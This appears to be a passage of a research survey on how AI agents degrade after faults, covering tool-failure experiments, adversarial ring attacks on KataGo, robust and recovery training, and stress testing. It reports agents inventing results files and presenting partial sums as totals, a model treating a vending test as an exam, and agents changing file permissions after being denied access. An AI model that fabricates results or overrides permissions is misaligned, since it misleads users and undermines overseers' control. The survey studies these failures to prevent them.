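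Claude Fable 5.2 ranked 12th in Andon Labs' test of AI models running a vending machine for a year. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, the model recognised that it was being tested. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It was partly right, since the test includes such difficulties by design. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Suspicion may have contributed to its low score, but the result does not show that it did.

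### Silent faults and invented answers

In these business simulations, setbacks happen at different times in different runs, which makes their effects hard to measure. Researchers can control the timing with fault injection, which means deliberately causing a failure to see how the system responds.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) injected nine types of fault into 30 tasks that involved files, databases and web requests. Each task needed two to seven tool calls and offered another route to the answer. Four models completed 2,100 runs with faults, and a separate model compared each final answer with the correct one.

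| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated | Fabricated, as a share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% | 51% |

A fabricated answer presents a wrong or unsupported value as fact. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated answers more than three times as often, so success rate does not measure how an agent fails.

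The type of fault mattered even more than the model. When a tool returned only part of the data, agents fabricated in 38% of runs. One agent received half the rows of a table and reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue, when the correct figure was $48,750. The 38% probably understates the danger, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the data was unchanged. When the system denied access to a file, agents fabricated in 15% of runs and admitted failure in 78%.

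To test whether the content caused this difference, Kaynar and colleagues injected a fault at the same point in every run and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs after partial data, 20% after an empty result and 16% after an explicit refusal.

Repeated failed retries do not appear to explain why agents fabricate. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 21% of runs, compared with 7% for those that repeated it three times or more. This does not necessarily mean that retrying prevents fabrication, since agents retried more after refusals, which are hard to mistake for data. When they received partial or garbled data, they repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, because nothing appeared to have failed.

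*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured this difference in detection in 1,920 trials on 24 tasks, using three models that reason before answering and a non-reasoning sibling of each. Three of the four faults (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) produced an error message. The fourth silently changed the result, for example by altering a number by 20% to 60%.

A separate model read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials after an error message but in only 58.8% after a silent change. They also did so in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded. If agents raise such false alarms at the same rate after a silent change, the change itself prompted a reaction in only about 44% of the remaining trials:

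$$\frac{0.588 - 0.268}{1 - 0.268} \approx 0.44$$

The corresponding figure for error messages is 88%. Agents evidently respond much more reliably to error messages than to the content of a result.

The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Kaynar and colleagues found that removing an agent's written reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6% but left the share of correct answers almost unchanged. In Kraishan's trials, reasoning models reacted to faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery was about the same.

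Both results can be right. Kaynar and colleagues compared the same model with and without reasoning, while Kraishan compared models with different training. Kraishan also judged detection only by what an agent wrote, so a model that detected a fault without mentioning it was scored as missing it.

Instructions helped little with silent faults. Kraishan added a line asking agents to check every result, but detection did not measurably improve. Kaynar and colleagues warned agents against fabrication, which reduced it from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but not when agents received partial data. They also had a stronger model monitor the agent and compare its final answer with the tool results. This raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication to 10.8%. With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38% to 32%, partly because the monitor usually intervened only after an error message.

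### The same error delivered differently

An agent may also respond badly to an error message it has received in full. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They kept the error text the same but varied where it appeared, whether the failed call stayed in the context, and whether a new user message followed.

In the first experiment, the researchers left a temporary error, such as a dropped connection, in the tool's result. Five of the six models retried the call in at most 37% of cases, although retrying was the right response. When the researchers instead removed the failed call and described the same error in the user's message, these five almost always acted correctly.

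But removing the failed call caused a different failure in Llama models. When an error was permanent, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases before the call was removed and in only 2% afterward. When the researchers kept the failed call and described the error in a new user message, the model stopped in every case. For Llama-3.1-8B, even the instruction "Do not call any tool again" had no effect without the new message.

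This result limits how widely we can apply the finding by Sinha and colleagues that models did better without old errors in the context. A wrong total in their addition task contains nothing useful, but a failed call can be evidence that the same call will fail again, so deleting it may remove the information the agent needs to stop retrying.

In many of these comparisons, the researchers also added a sentence telling the agent what to do. The tests therefore partly measure how well a model follows advice, not only whether it can diagnose an error unaided. How the advice was delivered still made a difference when the advice was identical.

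Woo and colleagues then built this form of delivery into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze, a test of tool failures, it raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones, but it had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks. In a small trial, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. Without the new delivery, the agent made up a results file in a third of runs with one model and half with another. With it, the agent reported the problem and made up no results in all 12 runs.

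### Five responses to a failed tool

Agents respond to failed tools in at least five ways, which belong to different stages of a collapse.

| Response | Example | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Endless retrying | Requesting data again and again from a service that refuses access | Poor recovery |
| Giving up too early | Abandoning a task after a temporary error | Misjudgement of the error, then poor recovery |
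| Inventing a result | Writing a results file without any data | Poor recovery |
| Carrying a wrong value forward | Reporting the sum of half a table as the total | Misjudgement, with late or no detection |
| Honest partial completion | Delivering what is available and naming what is missing | None, since this is graceful degradation |

Agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of Kraishan's trials, depending on the fault, but they usually changed the details of the call. They made identical calls in under 2% of trials. Retrying with changes is often sensible, so a high number of calls does not by itself indicate poor recovery.

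Giving up too early was a prominent failure in *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 47 office, shopping and other tasks with more than 300 tools that sometimes failed at random. GPT-5.1 completed only 19% of the tasks, and it often failed because it gave up after an error that it could have overcome. It averaged 2.6 successful tool calls per task, compared with 10.1 for human volunteers, who completed 94% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, averaged 10.2 and completed 55%.

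The study by Kaynar and colleagues uses "fabrication" for two of the responses. One is adding up half a table without detecting that the rest is missing. The other is making up a number after a refusal, when the agent has an explicit warning but recovers badly. Checking that every number can be traced to a tool result can catch the invented number, but the sum of half a table passes because it follows from data the agent received.

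The "honest failure" category includes runs with no answer at all, as well as honest partial completion. Since every task offered another route, some of the agents that gave no answer gave up too early. How far an agent should go depends partly on what it is authorized to do. When Kaynar and colleagues allowed agents to change file permissions themselves, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers after denied access rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. On a real system, the owner might have denied access deliberately, and reporting the problem would then be better than changing the permissions.

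### Ordinary errors or collapses

Many of these failures may be ordinary errors. A wrong total at the end of a task with five tool calls, for example, is not clearly a large and lasting fall in performance. Studies that measure what happens after a fault are more useful for distinguishing the two than studies that mainly measure the final result.

| Study | What it measures after a fault or error | What it measures at the end |
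|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Accuracy on later turns | Whether the whole run was free of errors |
| Backlund and Petersson | No fixed fault, but the day sales stop and records of individual runs | Net worth |
| Andon Labs, newer version | No separate score | Bank balance |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Number of repeated calls | Final answer |
| Kraishan | Reaction, next action, repetition and extra steps | Final state of the files, accounts and so on |
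| Woo and colleagues | Next action and up to five further turns | Success on whole tasks |
| Li and colleagues | No separate score | Final state |

*AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a larger vending simulation, also criticizes final scores for showing little about why an agent succeeded or failed. None of these studies had a stronger agent take over after the fault, so they cannot fully distinguish poor play from a position that no agent could have rescued.

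Kraishan's trials are the best evidence that the failures are ordinary. Even without a fault, two runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, a renamed parameter or a silent change, the figure was 59% to 60%, which is within normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly reduced agreement, to 39.9%, and part of that drop may have been unavoidable because the agent had lost a capability. The faults also added few steps, about 0.5 for a timeout and 1.9 for a renamed parameter.

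But these trials could easily miss a collapse. They stopped after 15 tool calls, which leaves little time for a lasting decline to show. They also judged recovery by the final state, which excludes what the agent tells the user. An agent that reads a wrong balance and reports it to the user can still count as having recovered if it leaves every account unchanged.

Kaynar and colleagues show that silent faults are often followed by confident wrong answers, but they do not report how often wrong answers occur without faults, so some of the errors might have occurred anyway. The experiment that changed only the content of the result provides stronger evidence, because that change must have caused the higher rate of fabrication after partial data.

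The clearest collapses occurred in the 2025 vending runs. When a delivery came a few hours later than the agent expected, it wasted hundreds of messages, although it still had money and could have continued. Those models are now old, and the balances of newer models show no sign of equally complete failures. The late-2026 fault experiments used short tasks and did not include models such as GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear how often today's strongest agents collapse during long tasks.

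## Training systems to recover

Developers can try to prevent a collapse at any of its three stages. They can train a system on more kinds of state so that it misjudges fewer of them, give it an earlier warning signal, or have it practise in states where something has already gone wrong. The most detailed record of an attempt to remove a known misjudgement comes from Go, where KataGo's developer and its attackers took turns patching and attacking it for well over a year.

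### Starting KataGo's games with rings on the board

In December 2022, David Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the ring attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found more kinds of ring. From each position, KataGo played both sides to the end, and the network learned from the result as usual.

In ordinary self-play, large rings are rare and neither copy tries to capture one. Starting a game only a few moves before such a capture avoids this problem, because the search can find the capture and the result then contradicts the network's estimate.

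After the new training, the original adversary no longer won any games. But when Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against a version of the system from May 2023, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues did the same with the December 2023 version, and their adversary won 65%.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the ring and gift attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring adversary's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary, which won 75% of its games against the May version. They started from an older adversary and used the equivalent of 293 days on a single V100 processor, about 0.7% of the computing used to train KataGo.

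The table shows how the adversary trained against each version did when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The last column includes the training of any older adversary that the new one started from.

| KataGo version | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no training on rings | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 75% | 9% |

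These figures can't be used to rank the versions by robustness, because some adversaries found better attacks than others. The adversary trained against the December 2023 version built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspected that few other shapes still worked. But a better attack existed. The next adversary, trained against the May 2024 version, also beat the December version in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained against the December version.

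People also found the trained versions harder to beat. Kellin Pelrine had beaten the 2022 program when it used 100,000 visits per move. According to *Positional adversarial training*, the researchers' annotated collection of games, Pelrine could make the gift attack work against the December 2023 version of KataGo only when it used a single visit. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

Pelrine failed more than 20 times with one of the newer ring attacks before winning at 512 visits. KataGo kept detecting the danger in time until he disguised the decisive move as an ordinary threat to cut off part of the group. He found the larger ring used by the last adversary easier, and won with it at 4,096 visits after two failures. In that game, KataGo strengthened its ring at move 142, when more valuable moves seemed available, but later let Pelrine wall it in. The training may have taught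 KataGo to detect some of the danger without teaching it how to respond.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions cover only the attacks that somebody has already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the process, starting from the June 2022 network. Each of nine rounds had two steps:

1. Train the defender until its results against the latest adversary stop improving. The defender plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.
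2. Freeze the defender and train the adversary against it, until the adversary wins most games at a chosen number of visits or uses up its computing budget.

With 256 visits, the defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary, though it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries were weak players. It also kept its defences against earlier adversaries. The researchers had not planned this, but it happened because the pool of recent games they trained on was large enough to contain games from every round.

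Each adversary responded with a different kind of ring. One put a small living group inside it, the next a very large group, and later ones a group involved in ko fights. The ninth used a diamond of four stones. A human player can answer all of these attacks in the same way, by capturing the inner group before the ring is captured, but the defender had to learn each variation mostly from scratch. The ninth adversary won 59% of its games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

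Wu's explanation, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, is that an adversary stops searching once it has an attack that works. It finds one or two of KataGo's many flaws, more or less arbitrarily, and perfects its attack on those, so each round repairs only one or two flaws.

Nine rounds of adversarial training did make some attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues tested the final defender against attacks it had not trained on by training two more adversaries without access to the defender's intermediate versions. Both won more than 80% of their games when the defender used 512 visits but no more than 5% at 4,096 visits, where their training stalled. The original adversary, by contrast, beat KataGo at high visits soon after learning to beat it at low visits.

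At low visits, the defender was no harder to attack than before. One of the new adversaries was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 days of computing on one processor, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat a KataGo with no defence. The new adversaries' failures at 4,096 visits do not prove that the defender is safe, because the original adversary also stalled for a while before it suddenly improved.

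Finding attacks took far more computation than training the defender against them. Over nine rounds, the defender's training took 282 processor-days and the adversaries' took 5,114, about 568 per round. At that rate, finding another 100 attacks would take 56,800 processor-days, more than KataGo's entire training had used by May 2024. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to find attacks, or updating a program while attackers are still probing it.

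The defender also became weaker at ordinary Go. The original network beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits, a difference of about 115 Elo points. Doubling a program's speed adds an estimated 150 to 250 points, according to KataGo's training site, so the defender lost less strength than it would from running at half speed. Some of the loss may have occurred because the experiment left out handicap games and several other features of KataGo's usual training.

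### KataGo's move to transformers in 2026

KataGo has since changed its network design. It released its first official version to support transformers in July 2026 and began switching self-play to them in late August. Its strongest reliably rated network is now a transformer. The training run that began in 2020 has produced more than 106 million games.

This makes KataGo stronger, but it is unclear whether it makes KataGo less vulnerable to ring attacks, because the site's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which seldom attack each other's rings. A transformer can combine information from the whole board more easily, and *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) lists rings and ladders as patterns that require this. But the vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues built also lost to a ring attack. Training a new adversary against the current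 network would be a more informative test than reusing an old one, which may fail only because its particular trap no longer works.

### Varied starts, generated environments and many opponents

KataGo's developers had used special starting positions before the ring attack. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a run in which they started some games from positions in a famously difficult Go problem. They did not give KataGo the moves that human experts preferred. They also reset White's compensation in each position to the value KataGo estimated to be fair at the time, varied randomly by about a point, so that a small mistake could decide the game.

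The same adjustment, a form of dynamic komi, could help train a program to recover. If the program starts a training game 30 points behind, giving it 30 points of compensation would make the result depend on how well it defends. The program would still need to use the real score in actual games.

Choosing starting states by hand requires somebody to know where the weaknesses are. Environment generation gives this job to a program, which changes features such as the layout of a maze or the bends in a racetrack. If the program simply looked for environments in which the agent scores badly, it would produce impossible ones. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, instead trained a second agent and had the generator look for a large difference between the two:

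$$\text{regret}(e) = J_e(\text{second agent}) - J_e(\text{first agent})$$

Here $J_e$ is an agent's average reward in environment $e$. The regret is 0 if neither agent can solve a maze or if both solve it easily. If the second agent earns 0.9 and the first earns 0.1, the regret is 0.8, and the first agent has something to learn. Regret estimates the gap between attainable and achieved reward, which distinguishes poor play from a poor position.

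Some failures require both an unusual environment and an unusual opponent. A racing program might handle a sharp bend alone and an aggressive rival on a straight, but not both at once. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that chooses environments and opponents in pairs for this reason. It also describes MADRID, which searches for situations where a trained agent fails and keeps a varied collection of them instead of just the worst. MADRID is faster than the attacks on KataGo because it does not train an adversary.

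These methods cannot find every weakness. A generator can vary only the features its designers let it vary, and a regret estimate depends on the second agent's ability. If both agents misjudge rings, neither exploits the other's mistake, so the estimated regret is close to 0 and the generator is not rewarded for producing more rings.

A related weakness of self-play is that the system's only opponent shares its habits. Training against a population of opponents addresses this. One such method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a growing set of strategies. It calculates how often to use each one so that no other strategy in the set does well against the mixture, then trains a new strategy to beat that mixture and adds it to the set. In rock–paper–scissors, a program that trains only against its latest opponent can cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever, while a program that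 keeps all three learns to mix them.

*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested the idea in two simple simulated games. An attacker needed more training to defeat an agent that had trained against a population of opponents, and larger populations gave more protection. This is encouraging, but the games were far simpler than Go, and the agents could still be beaten. AlphaStar trained against a league of agents, but in games against the public it still kept using tactics that were not working.

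The computation required also grows quickly, since a set of 50 strategies has 1,225 possible pairings to evaluate. New strategies help only if they behave differently from the old ones. For example, fifty copies of KataGo with slightly different opening habits might all play without ever forming rings of stones.

### Training for the worst case

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average result, which rare states barely affect. A robust Markov decision process maximises the worst result within a set of possibilities instead. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of acting over many steps. It specifies how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and what reward follows. The robust version treats those probabilities as uncertain:

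$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; \pi, P\right]$$

The set $\mathcal{U}$ contains every version $P$ of the probabilities that the designer wants to guard against. For each way of acting $\pi$, the minimum is its result under the worst $P$ for it, and the maximum is taken over all $\pi$ to find the one whose worst case is best. The reward at step $t$ is $r_t$, and $\gamma$, which is slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

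Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) turned this into a training method in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated robots to walk, hop or swim while a second agent pushed them, for example at the feet. The robot earned a reward for moving well, and the second agent earned the negative of that reward. The two learned in turns. These robots coped better than conventionally trained ones with later changes to their weight or the ground's friction, and their results varied less between training runs.

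This kind of training reduces misjudgements and also gives the robot practice in recovery, because repeated pushes keep it off balance much of the time. The limit on the second agent's force determines how strong a push the robot prepares for. If the limit is too low, the robot learns little, and if it is too high, the robot falls whatever it does.

A system trained to guard against too wide a range of cases becomes too cautious. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route, take a long route or stay parked. The short route scores 10 if it works and −50 if it fails. The long route scores 5 or −15, and staying parked scores 0. If both routes fail at a rate of $p$, the average score is $10 - 60p$ for the short route and $5 - 20p$ for the long one. The true failure rate is 2%, but the designer doesn't know this and picks an upper limit for $p$.

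| Highest failure rate feared | Worst case, short route | Worst case, long route | Choice | Real average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 | 4 | Short route | 8.8 |
| 20% | −2 | 1 | Long route | 4.6 |
| 30% | −8 | −1 | Stay parked | 0 |

A designer who will not accept a 30% failure rate ends up with a robot that never leaves the depot. Staying put is also unsafe for a robotaxi that has already stopped in traffic.

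The usual way to calculate a robust solution can exaggerate the danger further, because it allows the worst case to occur at every step. Suppose a route has ten junctions, each normally blocked 1% of the time, and a fault could raise that figure to 10% at any one of them, but only one. The chance of meeting a blockage is then at most about 18%. The usual calculation treats each junction separately, so it would assume 10% at all ten and arrive at about 65%. Designers can rule out such combinations, but doing so makes the problem harder to solve.

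The nine rounds of training on KataGo can also be seen as an attempt to solve this max–min problem, with opponents in place of transition probabilities. The defender prepared for the opponents that training had found, which were a tiny fraction of those that mattered. So a worst-case method can fail because the set of cases it considers is too narrow, as well as too wide, and the same system can have both faults. For example, a car might brake for every plastic bag and still have no response to a person trapped underneath it.

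### Disagreement as an early warning

A system that has misjudged a state could respond sooner if it could detect that its estimate was unreliable. One common method is to train several networks from different random starting weights and compare their answers. Training fits all of them to familiar states but doesn't force them to agree on unfamiliar ones. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles*, found that the predictions of such a group were less confident for kinds of images missing from its training.

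A Go program could use this signal to search longer, and a car could slow down. The signal fails, however, when all the networks make the same mistake. Let the error of each network be the sum of $b$, which all of them share, and an individual part that averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$. If the individual parts are independent, the average of $K$ networks has an expected squared error of

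$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

The disagreement between the networks measures $\sigma^2$ but not $b$. Suppose five networks put a player's chance of winning at 97%, 98%, 98%, 99% and 99%, when the true chance against this opponent is 5%. Their estimates differ by at most 2 percentage points, but all are wrong by more than 90.

Networks that learn from the same games are likely to share errors because they all lack the same examples. After Tseng and colleagues reported the gift attack, Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged those positions too. The adversary trained against the December 2023 network also beat every earlier network of the same design that the researchers tested. A committee of successive KataGo versions would therefore have misjudged the ring as safe. Separate training does not guarantee independent errors, since Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the vision transformer also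 misjudged rings.

KataGo's networks also predict the size of their own errors, and its developers improved this prediction in 2023. The networks learn to make it in the same training, so it is unlikely to flag a class of positions where that training has seldom exposed KataGo's errors.

Comparing networks with different training should work better. For example, KataGo could run its usual network alongside the final defender from the nine rounds of attacks. The two would probably evaluate many rings differently, and KataGo could then search longer or use the defender's evaluation. Running a second network of the same size on every position would halve the number of positions KataGo can examine in a given time. Running it only at the root of the search would add very little computation, but it would miss rings that appear later in a line.

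### Practice in the learner's own mistakes

A warning helps only if the system knows what to do next. In imitation learning, the worst-case cost of errors grows with $\epsilon T^2$ because the expert's recordings contain no examples of how to recover. DAgger, the method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed, supplies those examples:

1. Train the program on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the program act, possibly sharing control with the expert in early rounds, and record every state it reaches.
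3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train again and return to step 2.

If the program drifts towards the edge of a road, the expert says to steer back, and the next version learns from that example. Ross and colleagues tested this method, called DAgger, in the racing game Super Tux Kart. A program that learned only from an expert's laps kept falling off the track no matter how many laps it studied, because the laps were nearly all alike. A program trained with DAgger no longer fell off after 15 rounds of training.

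DAgger needs an expert to label thousands of states, including some that the expert would never reach. People find it hard to judge how far to turn a steering wheel when the car isn't responding to them. Letting a partly trained system act outside a simulator is also dangerous, so a safety driver may have to take over just before it reaches the states it would learn most from.

Practice runs will probably not include a surprise that the program rarely meets by itself. Developers can solve this by causing the surprise on purpose and then asking the expert what to do. This combines DAgger with the seeded starting positions used for KataGo.

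### Teaching language-model agents to repair a failed run

Developers often train language-model agents on successful runs, which creates the same gap. An agent that has seen only working tools has no example of what to do after a timeout.

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Shah and colleagues (2025) deliberately caused tool failures in an existing collection of tasks and added demonstrations of recovery. They trained models on more than 50,000 of these runs. The models recovered from 90% of failures, compared with 33% for a model trained on the original collection. CRITIC, a method in which a model uses tools to check and revise its own work, is a fairer comparison and reached 76%. *PALADIN* also looks up the most similar case in a list of known failures while it works, so not all of the improvement comes from training.

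Agents can also learn from their own failed runs. *Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts with a failed run and a successful one that begin the same way. The model being trained identifies the first step in the failed run that it can recognise as a mistake. The method cuts the run there, inserts a short remark that something has gone wrong, and continues with the steps from the successful run. After training on these repaired runs, the model can recognise mistakes earlier, and the process repeats. In three text-based environments, Agent-R performed 5.6% better than the methods it was compared with.

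Cutting at the first recognisable mistake teaches the agent to notice mistakes as early as it can, though it will still miss those it cannot recognise. Training data in which an agent finishes the whole task wrongly before correcting itself would teach it to detect mistakes late.

Learning to recover also depends on whose mistakes the training data contains. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that models learned little from a fixed collection of corrected answers, partly because the errors in it differed from those the models made after training. Having the models practise on their own current errors worked better, and DAgger is based on the same reasoning.

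Fault experiments from 2026 suggest two ways recovery training could go wrong. Woo and colleagues found that agents handled the same error differently depending on where it appeared in the context, so an agent trained on only one format may not recover when the error arrives in another. In Kraishan's trials, agents treated a result as suspicious in 27% of cases where nothing was wrong. Training only on runs with faults could raise that figure, because the agent would learn to expect faults. The training data should therefore include many ordinary runs in which the right response is to carry on. It should also include some silent faults, since agents already detect most error messages.

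### Fallback policies and requests for help

A system that cannot be trained to handle every surprise can hand control to a simpler one. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes a machine that is normally run by a complex controller, with a simple, well-tested controller on standby. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover it. Self-driving cars have a fallback of this kind, called the minimal risk condition.

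The switch is difficult to time. Uber's software in Tempe detected the emergency only when the car was too close to the pedestrian to stop. A monitor that switches earlier will interrupt the complex controller more often when nothing is wrong. The monitor also needs its own source of information. One that relied on KataGo's 99% estimate, for instance, would switch only after the ring was lost.

Hand-written precautions can also make a program lose games. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page of the researchers' game records, describes an adversary that passes several times at the start. When the adversary plays Black, KataGo could pass as well and win immediately with White's compensation points. But a default setting makes KataGo cautious about passing, so it plays on and often loses its ring. Turning the setting off defeats this adversary, but the researchers think an adversary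 trained with the setting off would have found a different attack.

Asking a person for help is the most flexible fallback, and false alarms are its main cost. Suppose that an agent misjudges one step in 10,000, and that its alarm goes off on 90% of misjudged steps and 1% of the others. In 10,000 steps, it raises about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 real ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is then

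$$p = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 100} \approx 0.9\%$$

Asking is worthwhile when $pL > c$, where $c$ is the value of the time spent answering and $L$ is the loss that a correct answer prevents, so $L$ must be more than 112 times $c$. If an answer takes a minute, the agent should ask before sending a large payment but not before opening a file it can close again. A person who has answered 100 needless questions may also stop reading them carefully and miss the real alarm.

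Some methods let a developer set the rate of mistakes in advance. Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, had a language model score several possible next actions for a robot. They chose a cut-off score using example tasks with known answers, so that the right action would pass in, say, 85% of new tasks. If only one action passes, the robot carries it out, and if several pass, it asks a person to choose. The robot asks less often than it would with a cruder rule that achieves the same success rate.

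The 85% success rate is an average over tasks drawn from the same source as the examples, so the rate for a rare class of task can be lower. If one task in 1,000 is a kind the model always misjudges with complete confidence, the robot never asks for help with that kind, and its overall success rate falls by no more than 0.1 percentage points. To protect that class, the developer would need examples of it to set a separate cut-off, and so would first have to know that it exists.

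## Testing how a system degrades

Ordinary testing rarely reveals a weakness that only shows in rare states. Suppose that each run has an independent probability $p$ of ending in a collapse. The chance of seeing no collapse in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ runs without a collapse, a tester can be 95% confident that the risk of collapse per run is below about $3/n$. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. Ruling out a collapse rate of one in 100,000 at this confidence level takes about 300,000 runs without a collapse. If one run collapses, the limit becomes about $4.7/n$, and the tester needs roughly 474,000 runs in total. Strictly, the count starts again whenever the developer changes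 the system.

Testers need far fewer runs if they cause the surprise on purpose. As with KataGo's rings, the risk from one kind of surprise is the chance that it occurs multiplied by the chance that it then causes a collapse, and a tester can measure the two separately. Suppose an agent lost its database connection ten times in 10,000 logged runs. The 95% upper limit on that frequency is about 0.17%. The tester then cuts the connection in 510 new runs and sees no collapse, which gives a 95% upper limit of $3/510$, or 0.59%, on the chance of collapse. Multiplying the two limits gives an upper limit on the risk of one in 100,000, after 510 new runs instead of 300,000. The confidence in this combined limit is at least 90% rather than 95%, because either of the two limits could be wrong.

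This result applies only to lost connections, and only if the staged losses resemble real ones. To use the method more widely, a tester has to know which surprises to cause.

### Predicting which starts will fail

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a neural network to predict which starting conditions would make an agent fail. A good agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they trained the network on records from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed.

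They tested this on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The table shows the median number of runs needed to find one failure, across five agents of each kind.

| Agent | Random starts | Predicted starts | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The time saved was smaller because the predictor also needs training. With training time included, the search was 27 times faster for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid. The humanoid had trained for fewer than 300,000 runs, and a random test would have needed more runs than that to have a 95% chance of seeing a single fall.

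Concentrating on hard starts exaggerates the failure rate, so the researchers weighted each result by how common its start was in ordinary use compared with the test. Suppose that hard starts make up 1% of ordinary runs but half of a 200-run test. Each failure from a hard start counts as $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$ of a failure. If the agent fails in 10 of the 100 hard runs and none of the others, the estimated failure rate in ordinary use is $10 \times 0.02 / 200$, or 0.1%, although the agent failed in 5% of the test runs.

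With this weighting, Uesato and colleagues estimated the car's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, from 750 runs instead of 11,000. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved during its training. Random testing could not rank 36 of them, because none of those 36 fell in the random tests. The weighted method picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

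The predictor works only if the weaker agents fail in much the same way as the final agent. The predictor would have had few examples of KataGo's ring error, because copies of KataGo seldom attack each other's rings.

### Searching for likely accidents

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. It used a form of MCTS to maximise

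$$R_E \cdot [\text{near-collision}] - d \cdot [\text{no near-collision}] + \sum_t \log \rho_t$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. $R_E$ is the reward for a near-collision, $d$ is the smallest distance between the aircraft, and $\rho_t$ measures how likely the pilots' manoeuvres at step $t$ are in real traffic. The distance term guides the search until it finds a near-collision, and the last term favours ordinary flying. Without it, the search could make one pilot dive into the other aircraft.

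The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. These figures are not accident rates, because each encounter began with aircraft likely to come into conflict, and the search looked for the worst plausible outcome. In some three-aircraft cases, ACAS X told all three to climb at the same rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The system coordinated aircraft in pairs, and its developers were already working on this rare problem.

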